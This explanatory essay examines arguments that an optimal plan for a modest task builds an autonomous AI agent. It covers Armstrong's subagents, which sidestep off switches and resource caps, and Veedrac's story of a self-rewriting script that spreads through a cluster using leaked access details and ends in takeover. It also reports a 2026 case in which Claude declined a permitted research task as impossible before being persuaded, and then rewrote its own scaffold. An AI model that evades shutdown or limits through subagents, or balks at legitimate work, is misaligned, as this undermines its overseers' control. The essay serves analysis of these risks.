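# Objections to the claim that the best plan for a bounded task is to build a general AI agent

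## The claim that good plans build agents, and what it assumes

One recurring argument about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence starts from a small, harmless request, such as asking a powerful planning system for a large batch of paperclips by tomorrow. The system searches for the best plan, which turns out to include creating an autonomous AI agent and leaving the job to it. If the argument works, neither modest requests nor purely advisory systems prevent the creation of autonomous agents, because the advice can be to build one. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on methods of controlling AI, made a version of the argument in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015). Its best-known form is *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a piece of fiction with commentary that the pseudonymous writer Veedrac posted on the forum LessWrong. Sceptics reply that building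 agents is slow, expensive and liable to wreck the task, that sensible people would not run the resulting code, that real planners settle for less than the best, and that a collection of specialised services could do the same work.

For example, a woman going away for two weeks might want her tomato plants to be alive when she gets back. Keeping them alive is a *bounded task*, meaning one with limited scope, time and resources and a recognisable end. She gives the task to a *planner*, which is any system that takes a goal and returns a plan, whether or not it also carries the plan out. A *plan* is a sequence of steps, or a program for choosing steps, meant to achieve a goal. The plan might be "stand the pots in a tray of water and draw the blinds". It might also be "connect a moisture sensor to a valve, and open the valve whenever the soil is dry", which uses a *controller*, a fixed rule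 or program that chooses actions from observations within one task and does no open-ended planning.

An *agent* repeatedly observes, plans and acts in pursuit of a goal. An example is a plant-care robot that detects yellow leaves, works out that the soil lacks nitrogen and changes the feed. A *general agent* can pursue goals across many domains, including ones its builder did not foresee. The same system could order the feed, call a plumber about a burst pipe and dispute the water bill. An *agent-building plan* includes a step that creates or launches an agent to do the rest. A *direct plan*, such as the tray or the valve, does the task without creating an agent.

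For tomatoes, the tray of water is hard to beat. Much of the dispute is over how many tasks are like the tomatoes.

### Armstrong's subagents

Armstrong came to the problem by considering off switches. Switching off an AI achieves little if it has already created *subagents*, further agents that carry on its task. He wrote that installing an off switch is trivial and that there are ways to motivate an AI to let people press it. But even an AI with a motive to shut itself down has no reason to shut down its subagents as well.

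The same manoeuvre gets round other restrictions. An AI told to achieve a goal within a fixed number of computer cycles can spend those cycles making a subagent with the same goal and no such limit. A cap on energy fails in the same way. An "oracle", an AI that is confined to an isolated computer and only answers questions, can stay there and plot to create an unconfined copy. A satisficer, which accepts the first option that meets a set standard, can meet it by creating a maximiser. Armstrong concluded that, whatever an AI's motivation, creating subagents that share it is "almost always a good idea". In 2016 he went further, writing that a powerful subagent that takes over the local universe is a solution to many of the goals an AI could have, and is "in a sense, the ultimate convergent instrumental goal".

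A convergent instrumental goal is a goal that is useful for achieving many different ends. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, lists the usual ones: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. It also gives the standard example of an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi but still has reason to gather resources without limit and remove possible threats. The list does not include making other agents. Armstrong presumably calls that goal "ultimate" because a strong enough subagent could provide everything on the list.

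His version relies on the assumption that the AI is restricted. In most of his examples, building a subagent is attractive because the subagent escapes a restriction placed on the AI. An unrestricted AI has less need of a subagent, although the extra help might still be useful. So the examples do not show whether a planner with an ordinary request and no such restriction would find building agents as appealing.

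One reader objected at the time that humans are also trying to create subagents, through AI research, and find it very hard. Humans would then show that a mind can be powerful and still unable to make agents. Armstrong answered that people would be considerably better at it if they could copy their brains and modify them at will. The reader then suggested denying the AI access to its own source code. Armstrong agreed that this was possible but considered it one more thing that could fail, and added that a world that has built one AI will have plenty of tools available for building others.

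Armstrong was less sure what a subagent is. A corporation might be one, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. The best definition he could find was that subagents are reactive intelligences able to plan, so a meteor on course for Earth would be diverted only if they existed. He immediately saw that an AI could get around this by programming its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition specifies. The moisture valve and the plant-care robot are easy to tell apart, but plenty of real software lies between them, and anyone writing a rule against "building agents" has to decide which of it counts as an agent.

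### The paperclip script

Veedrac wanted a case in which the AI, unlike Armstrong's, has no motives of its own. The story casts the reader as the builder of a language model, a system that predicts text, and opens with the builder's reasons for thinking it safe. The model has no wants. It can think coherently for only the equivalent of about ten human seconds, the span of a single pass through its network. Its ideas are never too advanced for people to check. It does not know the date or who is using it, and it does not prefer acting on the real world to acting on a fictional one. For some days it is simply useful.

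Then the builder needs paperclips, and asks for the best way to get lots of them by tomorrow. The model's answer is to buy them online, with two websites named. This is sensible and a little obvious, so the builder asks for a better way. This time the model returns a shell script, a short program for the computer's command line. The script queries the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips. For each idea it queries the model again, in a separate instance, for code that would put the idea into effect, and it runs whatever code comes back. (As printed, the script stores each idea under one variable name and retrieves it under a misspelling, so the second query would have contained no idea at all. Veedrac does not mention this, and it may be an accident.)

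In what Veedrac calls "the true ending", the builder reads and understands the script but declines to run it. The script might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders with Amazon. The builder takes the original advice, moves on to the next job and gives the matter little more thought.

The long second half describes what would have happened otherwise. The code might have crashed because errors in one generated program spread to the others. It might have made some headway by trying many reasonable ideas at once, while also making some unwanted purchases. Or one instance of the model might have inferred from the task description that it was part of a badly coordinated agent, and suggested a fix, such as measuring the remaining time and passing the figure on to later queries. To act on that suggestion, the next program has to recreate the script that launched it, with changes, and the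 changed version makes further changes. Copies spread across the local computing cluster, using access details left in the command history, until one branch starts keeping its results in a database, outperforms the rest and shuts them down, and the scenario ends with everyone dead.

Veedrac insists that the model had no hidden motive for writing the script. Training had made it good at producing intelligent answers. It roughly knew about running a model in a loop, and could estimate that this would work without knowing every detail of how the program would run. In Veedrac's words, the model "used an agent because it was an effective tool it had on hand." If the builder forbids the model to call itself, its next answer is to get hold of another model and give that one the instruction. The title reflects Veedrac's view that the danger lies in very strong optimisation over a wide range of possible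 answers, and that agents are merely the means by which it does harm. Veedrac was responding to an aside in Scott Alexander's essay *Practically a Book Review*, which discusses a debate between the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. The aside treated "consequentialist", meaning a system that chooses by looking at results, as another word for "agent-like". The model in Veedrac's story is meant to be consequentialist without being agent-like.

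Veedrac considers the script an agent because it has a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. By a stricter test it falls short, because it goes through a list once and never checks the results of its actions. It becomes an agent in the full sense only in the third continuation, when later programs start to observe and correct earlier ones.

Many readers admired the post. The sharpest criticism came from a commenter who felt that Veedrac had started with a high-level intuition, built elaborate explanations around it and then ["phrased it as an argument"]. The commenter also thought it misleading to picture a planner that works out every step in advance, with agency entering only when someone executes the plan, because in realistic cases one has to think while acting. Veedrac replied that the system in the story does produce its actions step by step, and that being able to think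 of a good next action is still different from being the thing that takes it. The commenter admitted to not having read the post very carefully but maintained the objection.

The critic seems right on the main point. Veedrac assumes that a self-improving agent would serve the paperclip request very well, and calls this "pure coincidence", but this assumption is what the two sides disagree about. A builder who can order online and has a deadline of tomorrow seems to have little to gain from the script. The story does support a narrower, still useful claim that a system with no wants or ambitions can propose an agent-building plan *if* that plan is the better one.

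The claim applies to planners that may return any plan or program. It does not cover a system that can only return a number, or a choice among five approved suppliers. In the comments, one reader gave the example of measuring a piece of wood to extreme precision, where the capabilities involved might be dangerous but the output is a harmless number on paper. Veedrac accepted the example and explained that such a narrow output leaves little room for anything surprising. The shortest program that would get the measurement performed leaves much more room, because programs can do almost anything.

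### Four steps

Several things must be true for a request for paperclips to end with a general agent at work, and for this to be hard to avoid. Each standard objection is a reason to doubt one of them.

| Step | What has to be true | Objections that attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The agent-building plan does better on the task than any direct plan | A direct plan or a controller is enough; building an agent costs time and money; the agent may spoil the task |
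| Selection | The planner's search reaches that plan and returns it | Real planners stop at a good enough plan, or choose among ordinary ones |
| Carrying out | A person, or the planner itself, puts the plan into effect | People who check plans would refuse to run unverified autonomous code |
| Need | Nothing short of a general agent would serve as well | Many specialised services can meet the same needs |

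Armstrong's phrase about convergent goals tells us less about how to score plans than it first appears to. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalizes three versions of instrumental convergence, which differ in strength. It defends the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but proves that neither power nor any other such goal gives a complete ordering of the options an agent might face. For some pairs of options, knowing that something is useful for most goals does not tell you which option is better. A capable agent in the house may be useful for nearly every purpose its owner could have, and the tray of water may still be the better plan for the tomatoes. The paper expects convergence to predict more where an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which a bounded task does not involve unless it happens to create such a chance.

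A planner may not return the plan that scores best. Its search may never reach that plan, or it may return a worse plan that builds an agent, because such plans are common in its training data or because the user keeps asking for something cleverer. The paperclip script could easily be an example of the latter, since it appeared only after the builder had turned down a perfectly good answer. So showing that agents are a poor way to get paperclips does not show that planners won't propose them.

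The story's ending supports the sceptics on the step of carrying out the plan, because the person at the terminal looked at the code and said no. Veedrac acknowledges that this could be read as showing that systems which are not agents are much safer. Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "tool" AI, which shows people a plan and leaves them to carry it out, relies on that kind of refusal. A commenter answered that if such a system exists, "someone is going to run that code", and that somebody could well build a product that runs it at the press of a button. Veedrac was wary of this argument, since the models of 2022 posed no such danger and "don't run code from neural networks" is too narrow a lesson. Text can influence the world in many ways, and code is just an especially quick and precise one.

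Some arithmetic shows what the commenter's point is worth. The probability that a request ends with a running agent is

P(agent runs) = P(planner proposes one) × P(someone carries it out, given the proposal).

Suppose, with invented figures, that building an agent is the best plan for 30% of requests, and that the planner returns that plan in half of those cases. In 5% of the other requests, it returns such a plan even though a direct plan would do better. It therefore proposes an agent in 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 18.5% of cases. If users turn down four in five of these proposals, 3.7% of requests end with an agent running, or about one in 27. Over a hundred independent requests, the chance of at least one running agent is 1 − 0.963¹⁰⁰, or roughly 98%. When very many people are asking, individual caution is unlikely to prevent every agent from running unless nearly everyone is cautious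 or something other than individual judgement blocks the plan. A running agent is not necessarily a disaster, though, since two of the three continuations that Veedrac imagines end in a crash or a pile of unwanted paperclips.

The need step compares whole ways of supplying what people want, whereas scoring compares plans for a single request, given the tools available. A general agent might be someone's best option now only because nobody has yet built a specialised service that would do the job better. If such services can do everything people want done, a society could do without general agents at little loss. The main argument that it could is Eric Drexler's services model, which describes advanced AI as many task-focused services. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, by a researcher at the group Convergence, treats it as an open question whether advanced AI will be agentic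 by default, with scenarios that range from catastrophe as the normal outcome to systems that remain more like tools.

### What "building an agent" means

People on the two sides often use "building an agent" to mean different activities, and clarifying which one they mean resolves some of their disagreement.

The easiest way to build an agent is to launch an existing model inside an existing *scaffold*, which is ordinary code that calls the model in a loop and lets it act through tools. Anyone who already has this software installed only has to type a request. Addy Osmani's *Lesson 6*, a tutorial on how agents plan, gives the example of summarising a team's activity for the week on the code-hosting site GitHub. The system takes the task, gathers what it has to work with (access to GitHub, a document writer, a calendar and a two-page limit), decides to start with the list of team members,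 and calls the tool that fetches it.

Designing a new scaffold takes more work, because a person or a model has to write the code that controls when the scaffold calls its model, what it stores and how it handles errors. This can be a few lines, as in the paperclip story, or a large engineering project. Training a new model takes far more, including data, specialised hardware and a great deal of money, so it is not a practical way to get some paperclips by tomorrow.

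Armstrong's early critic, who noted how hard humans find it to make agents, was talking about creating a new mind, which is closest to training. The objection that building an agent takes too many resources is also strongest for training, and it nearly disappears when a single command can start the agent. Armstrong himself uses more than one meaning. An oracle that makes an unconfined copy of itself is launching something that already exists, while the subagent that takes over the local universe sounds like a new and much stronger creation. The objection about people who check plans also depends on the meaning, since they might well refuse to run a page of unfamiliar self-calling code but are much less likely to refuse to open an assistant that their whole office uses every day.

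If building an agent only means launching an existing model in a scaffold, the plan scores better because it is easy to carry out, but the claim has less worrying consequences. A planner adds little danger by suggesting an agent that anyone could have launched anyway, and that agent can do only what its model and scaffold already allow. To be alarming, the claim needs an agent that is as easy to launch as an existing one but becomes as powerful as a newly created one. Veedrac tries to describe such an agent in the third continuation. Its model never improves and is "no smarter than it was before", but its scaffold rewrites itself until a few lines of script have become a coordinated swarm. Whether better scaffolding can make a fixed model that powerful is an engineering question that the story does not answer.

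## Which tasks need an agent to carry them out

An agent-building plan can score better than a direct plan only if the agent contributes something, most obviously by making decisions after the planner has finished. A fixed list of steps settles every decision in advance. That works for the tray of water, since the tomatoes can draw water from it in any weather. A fixed list fails when the right step depends on a fact that nobody knows when the plan is made, and no single sequence of steps covers all the possibilities.

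### A hundred doors and a guard

Armstrong gave an example in his 2016 notes on subagents. An AI called Clippy wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door permanently seals the others. In a few minutes Clippy will fall asleep, a few seconds before an announcement reveals the right door. Before it sleeps, it can program a simple robot that has a sound recorder. The robot has a 1% chance of getting the paperclip if it picks a door at random and a 100% chance if it uses the announcement.

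The whole gain comes from *feedback*, meaning information that reaches the robot while it is carrying out the plan. But the program that captures the gain is a single rule, "go to the door whose number you heard". The robot needs no ability to plan, so it is a controller. Even a poor controller does well here. If the robot hears correctly with probability h and otherwise picks a door at random, then

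P(success) = h + (1 − h)/100,

which comes to 80.2% for a robot that hears correctly four times in five. Clippy would gain more from a better microphone than from a cleverer robot.

It also matters that the doors seal. If they stayed unlocked, a deaf robot could find the paperclip every time by opening them in order from 1 to 100. Researchers on automated planning call a plan like this *conformant*, meaning that it works however the unknown facts turn out. The tray of water is another example. A *contingent* plan branches on what the robot observes. Branching is useful mainly when mistakes are hard to undo or trying everything would take too long.

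Armstrong then adds a human guard who tries to keep the robot away from every door. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without knowing where the guard is, while one with a giant cannon has to find out. A robot with neither weapon has to talk its way past the guard by negotiation, seduction or trickery. Armstrong wanted a scale of information processing that might help to define a subagent. The scale runs from a robot that walks to a random door up to one that Clippy has moved into and controls completely. Adding more guards, or more competent ones, would produce cases in between. He thought the definition would probably fail without some further idea.

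How much intelligence the robot needs to get past the guard depends on its equipment. The bomb and the cannon let it use force instead, and a pass signed by the guard's employer might work just as reliably. So a difficult obstacle does not necessarily require an agent, because the planner may be able to deal with it beforehand.

If the obstacle remains, an opponent is worse than bad luck. Suppose the conversation with the guard can go 1,024 ways, and Clippy has prepared a perfect reply for 1,000 of them and nothing for the rest. If all the ways are equally likely, the robot gets past 97.7% of the time. A guard who knows about the gaps will steer the conversation into one of them, and the robot will never get past. In general, if branch i occurs with probability pᵢ and the plan succeeds in it with probability sᵢ, the plan's chance of success is

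- Σ pᵢsᵢ when chance picks the branch;
- min sᵢ when a fully informed opponent picks it.

An agent that can work out a new reply on the spot has no fixed list of gaps for the guard to exploit, although it may have other weaknesses.

The case for a general agent is strongest when a task combines opposition with an open-ended range of surprises. Opposition alone does not call for one. A chess opponent does everything the rules allow to defeat the plan, but chess programs win anyway because the rules define every possible move. The guard has no such limits. He can ask for money, phone a colleague or start crying, and Clippy could not list everything he might do.

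### How large a fixed plan becomes

Another weakness of contingent plans is their size. Suppose the right response depends on 20 yes/no observations, such as whether the tomatoes' soil is dry on each of 20 mornings. A plan that lists a response to every combination has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 branches. Each further observation doubles the number, so 40 observations give more than a trillion. The moisture valve handles every combination by opening whenever the soil is dry.

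In the planning literature, the general form of such a compact plan is a *finite-state controller*. It has a fixed number of internal states, which serve as its memory, and a table that gives an action and a next state for each combination of state and observation. "Water if the soil is dry" needs one state, because nothing has to be stored. "Water if the soil has been dry two mornings running" needs two, to record whether the soil was dry yesterday. "Add feed on every fifth dry morning" needs five, to keep count. The number of states each plan needs does not depend on the length of the holiday.

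A short program is only possible if the right responses follow a pattern. Suppose each of the 1,048,576 combinations calls for one of two actions, and knowing the right action for some doesn't help with the others. A table of the answers takes one bit per combination, or 128 kilobytes, which is easy for a computer to handle but impractical for a person to read. There are 2^1,048,576 such tables, but fewer than 2^1,048,566 programs that are more than ten bits shorter than the table. So fewer than one table in 1,024 can be produced by such a program. The programs for thermostats and moisture valves are short because heat and water behave regularly, and a planner can use that regularity only if it knows about it.

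Compactness therefore favours plans that contain programs, but in most cases the program is a controller. An agent has the advantage when the right responses can be worked out from the goal but no simpler rule produces them. For example, the shortest instruction for handling the guard may be "say whatever will get you past him". The plan is one line long if the robot already has a model that can work out what to say, but it would be enormous if Clippy had to supply the model. So whether an agent makes the plan more compact depends on how much work it takes to build one.

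Another way to avoid writing out the branches is to plan one step at a time. Martin Randall suggested this for chess in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong post by Raemon. A complete list of replies to everything a grandmaster might do would be far too long. A more useful plan would be to advance the queen's pawn, look at the board and ask for another plan. The player and the planner then repeatedly observe, plan and act, so together they amount to an agent, though nobody has built a new one.

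This arrangement needs a person who is present and quick enough. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) gives examples where it fails. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI would naturally develop as software that makes suggestions, since most software does. Yudkowsky replied that most code doesn't make suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, a car applies stability control without a pop-up message, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Human advice in such cases takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. Yudkowsky was right about this, but none of his examples is a general agent, and most are plain controllers. The need for speed is a good reason to take the person out of the loop but a weaker reason to put a general agent in, because the fastest decisions are often the most routine.

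### Problems that need an invention

Other bounded tasks are hard because nobody knows how to do them, even though nothing resists and nothing unexpected happens. Yudkowsky's example in the same reply is the Rubik's Cube. Karnofsky had sketched a planner that works like Google Maps. It would predict the outcome of every possible action, using something like human prediction on better hardware, and display the action that scores best. Yudkowsky answered that even Google Maps does not check every route, and that the ordinary human way of thinking is not enough for hard problems, however fast it runs.

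Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some Rubik's Cube positions need at least 20 moves, and then another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in at most 20. By Yudkowsky's account, this took several computer scientists, basic mathematical research and a computer cluster. Nobody can see a 20-move solution by looking at a scrambled cube, so people studied the deep structure of the puzzle and then wrote code that works quite differently from their own minds. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner must be able to do original computer science and write its own code if it is to improve on humanity's best solutions.

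The code in this example is a narrow solver. It takes in a scrambled cube, returns a list of moves and stops. The list is a fixed plan of the simplest kind. Nothing changes the cube except the moves themselves, so someone who could turn the faces accurately could carry out the plan with their eyes shut. All the difficulty is in *finding* the plan, since carrying it out requires no decisions.

Yudkowsky used the cube to argue against the idea that a planner could be very powerful and yet as simple inside as a route finder. He did not offer it as proof that good plans contain agents, and it does not show that they do. If he is right, a planner for hard problems has to conduct research, which usually means trying things, looking at the results and trying something else, as an agent does. A planner that cannot do this itself might propose an agent to do it, so the argument gives some support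 to agent-building plans for unsolved problems, but none to such plans for problems that somebody has already solved. A planner asked about the cube today could download a solver. A commenter on Raemon's post similarly said that a person told to win at chess would buy a copy of Stockfish, a strong chess program, instead of learning the game.

### The dispute over hard tasks

Raemon's post takes the more pessimistic view of hard tasks. It is a lightly fictionalised conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth about why a planner that only gives advice might still be dangerous. In the main example, curing cancer, Wentworth says that most plans that would actually work involve gathering resources and having something pursue the goal by looking at consequences. This claim is about the typical plan, so its force depends on how a planner chooses among plans. Raemon adds that safety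 becomes difficult exactly when the task does, because a hard task needs a powerful plan, and it is not easy to define a search that returns powerful plans but excludes the lethal ones.

Richard Ngo replied by applying Raemon's argument to a list of nine tasks. In order, they include beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer and, last, taking over the galaxy. Ngo thought the argument clearly failed for chess, very probably failed for the poem and likely failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure in every case, so it cannot explain why curing cancer should be more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess. People need a lot of agency to do difficult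 science, but they are also poor at abstract thinking, which is why modest programs can beat them at chess. Perhaps systems much less agentic than people could also beat them at cancer research.

Randall tried to show that the argument works even for chess. A planner maximizing the chance of victory would account for the risk that the player might have a heart attack or become arrogant. It might advise the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would gather that the player knew about his affair, and would lose as gracefully as he could. Ngo accepted that highly agentic systems would do such tasks better, but maintained that they are "not necessary to complete the task very well". If he is right, selecting AI systems for very good performance need not produce highly agentic ones. Randall then quoted Raemon's line about powerful plans back to Ngo, and said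 he now understood Ngo to be offering chess as a task that is hard for people but needs no powerful plan, and for which a search is easy to specify. Ngo agreed.

Raemon links difficulty to powerful plans. Chess is an exception, but it doesn't show how common exceptions are. Garrett Baker, another commenter, thought the exception for chess should make people *more* pessimistic about other tasks. Chess is safe because anyone can check that a plan contains only legal moves. A planner with a wider choice of actions has no reason to prefer the simple plan, and might add a step that lobotomises the opponent before the match or hands the game to an agent.

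Another commenter's suggestion may be the most useful: judge a task by how isolated it is from the real world as well as by how hard it is. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Founding a billion-dollar company is hard and closely tied to the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times as much. He got no precise answer, but someone compared the company with an algorithm that plays the stock market well. The algorithm might earn a billion dollars without being dangerous, but a company that has to make a real product and beat established rivals needs a system that can outwit people.

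Isolation has the same effect here as the absence of the guard. Unlike a business rival, a proof doesn't change when someone attacks it. This supports Ngo on part of his list, but it doesn't settle his wider question, because medicine is less isolated than mathematics and less adversarial than business.

Ngo was also using "agentic" in a special sense, which he described in the thread as something close to being relatively better at taking over the world than at other things. By the ordinary definition, a system that spends a week designing experiments, running them and revising its plans is an agent, even if it would be very bad at politics.

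### Two hard tasks from 2026

According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the tasks on Ngo's list, in November 2026. The article reports that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies in AI-assisted research.

The first concerns *quadratic fields*, the number systems mathematicians make by adding the square root of a number to the fractions. An ordinary whole number splits into primes in only one way, but in a quadratic field this can fail, and an object called the class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistical patterns in these groups. For an odd prime ℓ, the *ℓ-torsion* consists of the elements that return to the identity when combined with themselves ℓ times. They predicted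 that its average size, over the fields that use square roots of negative numbers, is 2. Davenport and Heilbronn had proved the case ℓ = 3 in 1971, but for ℓ = 5 nobody had even shown that the average was finite.

In December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a paper with a proof that the average for ℓ = 5 is exactly 2, and reported that a computer had checked the main theorems. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) credits the discovery and the later advances to Cogentic, a system that coordinates many AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The agents ran on an internal version of Google's Gemini 4 model.

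The fullest description of Cogentic is in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In each round, a central scheduler splits the problem into several lines of attack and assigns them to independent provers, which work in parallel. Some reviewers then check the drafts one at a time, while others compare all the drafts from a round to find blind spots that the provers share. All reviewers treat every step as wrong and every citation as fake until shown otherwise. When a draft fails, the system extracts any smaller results that are sound, checks them again and enters them in a permanent ledger, along with the dead ends. The scheduler may not judge the mathematics or favour a line of attack.

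Cogentic first reduced a 26-year-old bound to within a logarithmic factor of the target, then removed that factor, which showed that the average is bounded. When the team pressed for the exact value, Cogentic showed that the average is greater than 1, and finally that it is 2. The central trick was to replace one difficult relation with two easier ones. If x has order 5, then 5x = 0. Setting y = 2x gives 2y = 4x = −x, so the relations 2x = y and 2y = −x can replace the original, and they have lower degree. Cogentic then needed ergodic theory, which studies how moving systems behave in the long run, to show that the error terms vanish.

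This fits Yudkowsky's prediction quite well. The problem needed new ideas, and a process of trial, criticism and revision found them. But if a proof counts as a plan, this plan leaves nothing to carry out. Besides the proof, Cogentic produced its ledger of checked results and a version of the main theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. 新智元 also reports that after the agents finished the proof, Pagano extracted a general method from it and gave them the method to use on other problems. The agents produced a new proof of the 1971 theorem and a second paper, on the case ℓ = 3.

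A second system, Aletheia 2, used the same idea to improve a bound for ℓ = 7. According to Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), its predecessor, Aletheia, combined an advanced version of Google's reasoning model Gemini Deep Think with heavy use of tools such as web search. None of these accounts describes either system designing a new kind of agent. People had built both in advance, and the scheduler launched provers within an existing structure. Cogentic was not made for this one conjecture either, since Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, reports that it had posted six other proofs in a single day the week before.

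The other case, an attack on HAWK, ends in a working program. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees.

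People supplied the scaffold, which let several agents work together in a closed environment with mathematical software and published papers. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The agents reviewed the literature, reasoned and ran experiments. Two of them investigated the idea that became the attack. One rejected it too early, but the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed.

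The agents built the attack and a set of programs to test it from end to end. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, reports that the code runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, which its designers had provided as a challenge. It adds that the attack extends well-known tools and does not invent fundamentally new mathematics. As in the Rubik's Cube example, agents did the research and produced a narrow solver, which takes in a public key and recovers the secret one.

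### When the model rebuilt its own scaffold

The same work at Anthropic produced a closer match to an agent-building plan. Another researcher set Claude to attack AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version in question scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study weaker versions with fewer rounds to see how many rounds their attacks can break. The researcher built a scaffold for Claude to propose and test hypotheses. At first Claude would not work on the problem, saying that it was impossible to improve on existing attacks. The researcher told it that models tend to think this and need a lot of prompting. Anthropic reports that Claude responded by rewriting the scaffold to tell the agents to look for genuinely new ideas.

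The change worked. Claude found some promising ideas for attacking six rounds of the cipher, and the researcher then asked for an attack on seven. Over the next three days Claude needed only three substantive prompts, each in effect telling it to keep looking for something difficult. It eventually found an attack on the seven-round version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though the attack doesn't break the full cipher. By the end Claude had written about a billion *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models produce.

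Here a model with a bounded task changed the agent system that was working on the task, which produced a better result. As in the paperclip story, the change came after a person had rejected the first answer, though here that answer was only that nobody could do the task. The new scaffold left the model inside it unchanged and, as far as Anthropic describes it, mainly gave the agents better instructions. This is evidence that agent-building steps can improve the score on hard research when the scaffold and the model already exist, though it is far from building a general agent that acts freely in the world.

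Other work from 2026 supports this. Numina Fuse, a tool for translating mathematics into Lean, began the year with a fixed sequence of agents, paced by human review. It then moved to a coordinating agent that sends out specialists, provers and "parallel children on its own" (Asher, Cao and colleagues, *Numina Fuse*, 2026). Its developers had designed for this shift, expecting agents to take over more of the work as models improved. Such software now commonly chooses which agents to launch as the work proceeds.

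A team of agents can also do things that one agent cannot. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents share discoveries through a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of novel problem solving, a communicating team matched the success rate of four times as many agents working alone, and reliably solved one task that no single agent could solve. In another test, four agents worked together to write the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits. Their program took up 1,957 bytes, against 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best of four agents working separately. Here again, general-purpose agents produced a tiny specialised program. However, independent agents could do better when computing power was short or when there was no clear measure of progress.

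These results support the pessimists about *finding* plans. Systems that work on a problem for days, run experiments and revise their approach are agents in the ordinary sense, and they did far better on these tasks than anything simpler had. The models inside them are also general. Anthropic had already used Mythos Preview to find security flaws in almost every piece of software it tried. Ngo hoped that science would need much less agency than people have, which looks doubtful if agency means sustained independent work. None of these tasks tested agency in the sense of being good at taking over the world.

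The evidence on *carrying out* plans favours the sceptics. The agents produced proofs and small programs, which nobody needed an agent to use. But these tasks were unusually suitable. A proof checker or a recovered key shows quickly and clearly whether an idea has worked, which is the condition that Park and colleagues found important, and nobody was reacting to what the agents did. Someone who founds a company waits months to learn whether a decision was right, while competitors react to it. Curing cancer falls somewhere between the two. An AI system might identify a promising drug in the way that Cogentic found its proof, and the result could be just a formula on a page. The trials that follow involve patients, doctors and regulators, any of whom may do something unexpected. At present, people deal with those surprises.

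## The cost and delay of building an agent

Building an agent can be the worse plan even if the agent would do the task better than any direct plan, because building it takes money and time. This matters most for bounded tasks, since the agent may never be used for anything else.

### The break-even point

Suppose an agent costs C₀ to build and c₁ for each use, and succeeds with probability p₁. The existing method needs no building, costs c₀ for each use and succeeds with probability p₀. After n uses the existing method has cost nc₀ and produced np₀ successes on average, so each success has cost c₀/p₀. The agent has cost C₀ + nc₁ and produced np₁ successes. It is the cheaper source of successes when

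(C₀ + nc₁) / (np₁) < c₀ / p₀.

Multiplying both sides by np₁ and collecting the terms in n gives the *break-even point*, the number of uses after which the agent has repaid the cost of building it:

n = C₀ / (c₀·p₁/p₀ − c₁).

The first term in the bracket is the cost of matching one use of the agent with the existing method, and c₁ is the agent's cost for that use. If the bracket is zero or negative, the agent saves nothing on any use, so no number of uses can recover the cost of building it.

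In an invented example, a neighbour waters the tomato plants for $20 a holiday, and the plants survive 80% of the time. A plant-care robot costs $600 to build and $5 a holiday to run, and the plants survive 96% of the time. Adjusted for the robot's higher survival rate, the neighbour's price is equivalent to 20 × 0.96/0.80 = $24 a holiday. The robot therefore saves $19 a holiday and breaks even after 600/19, or about 32, holidays, which takes 16 years at two holidays a year. For a single holiday, each surviving crop costs $630 with the robot and $25 with the neighbour. A firm that used the robot for 1,000 holidays would pay $5.83 per surviving crop. The robot would never break even if it cost $24 or more a holiday to run. It would also never break even against the tray of water, which costs nothing to use.

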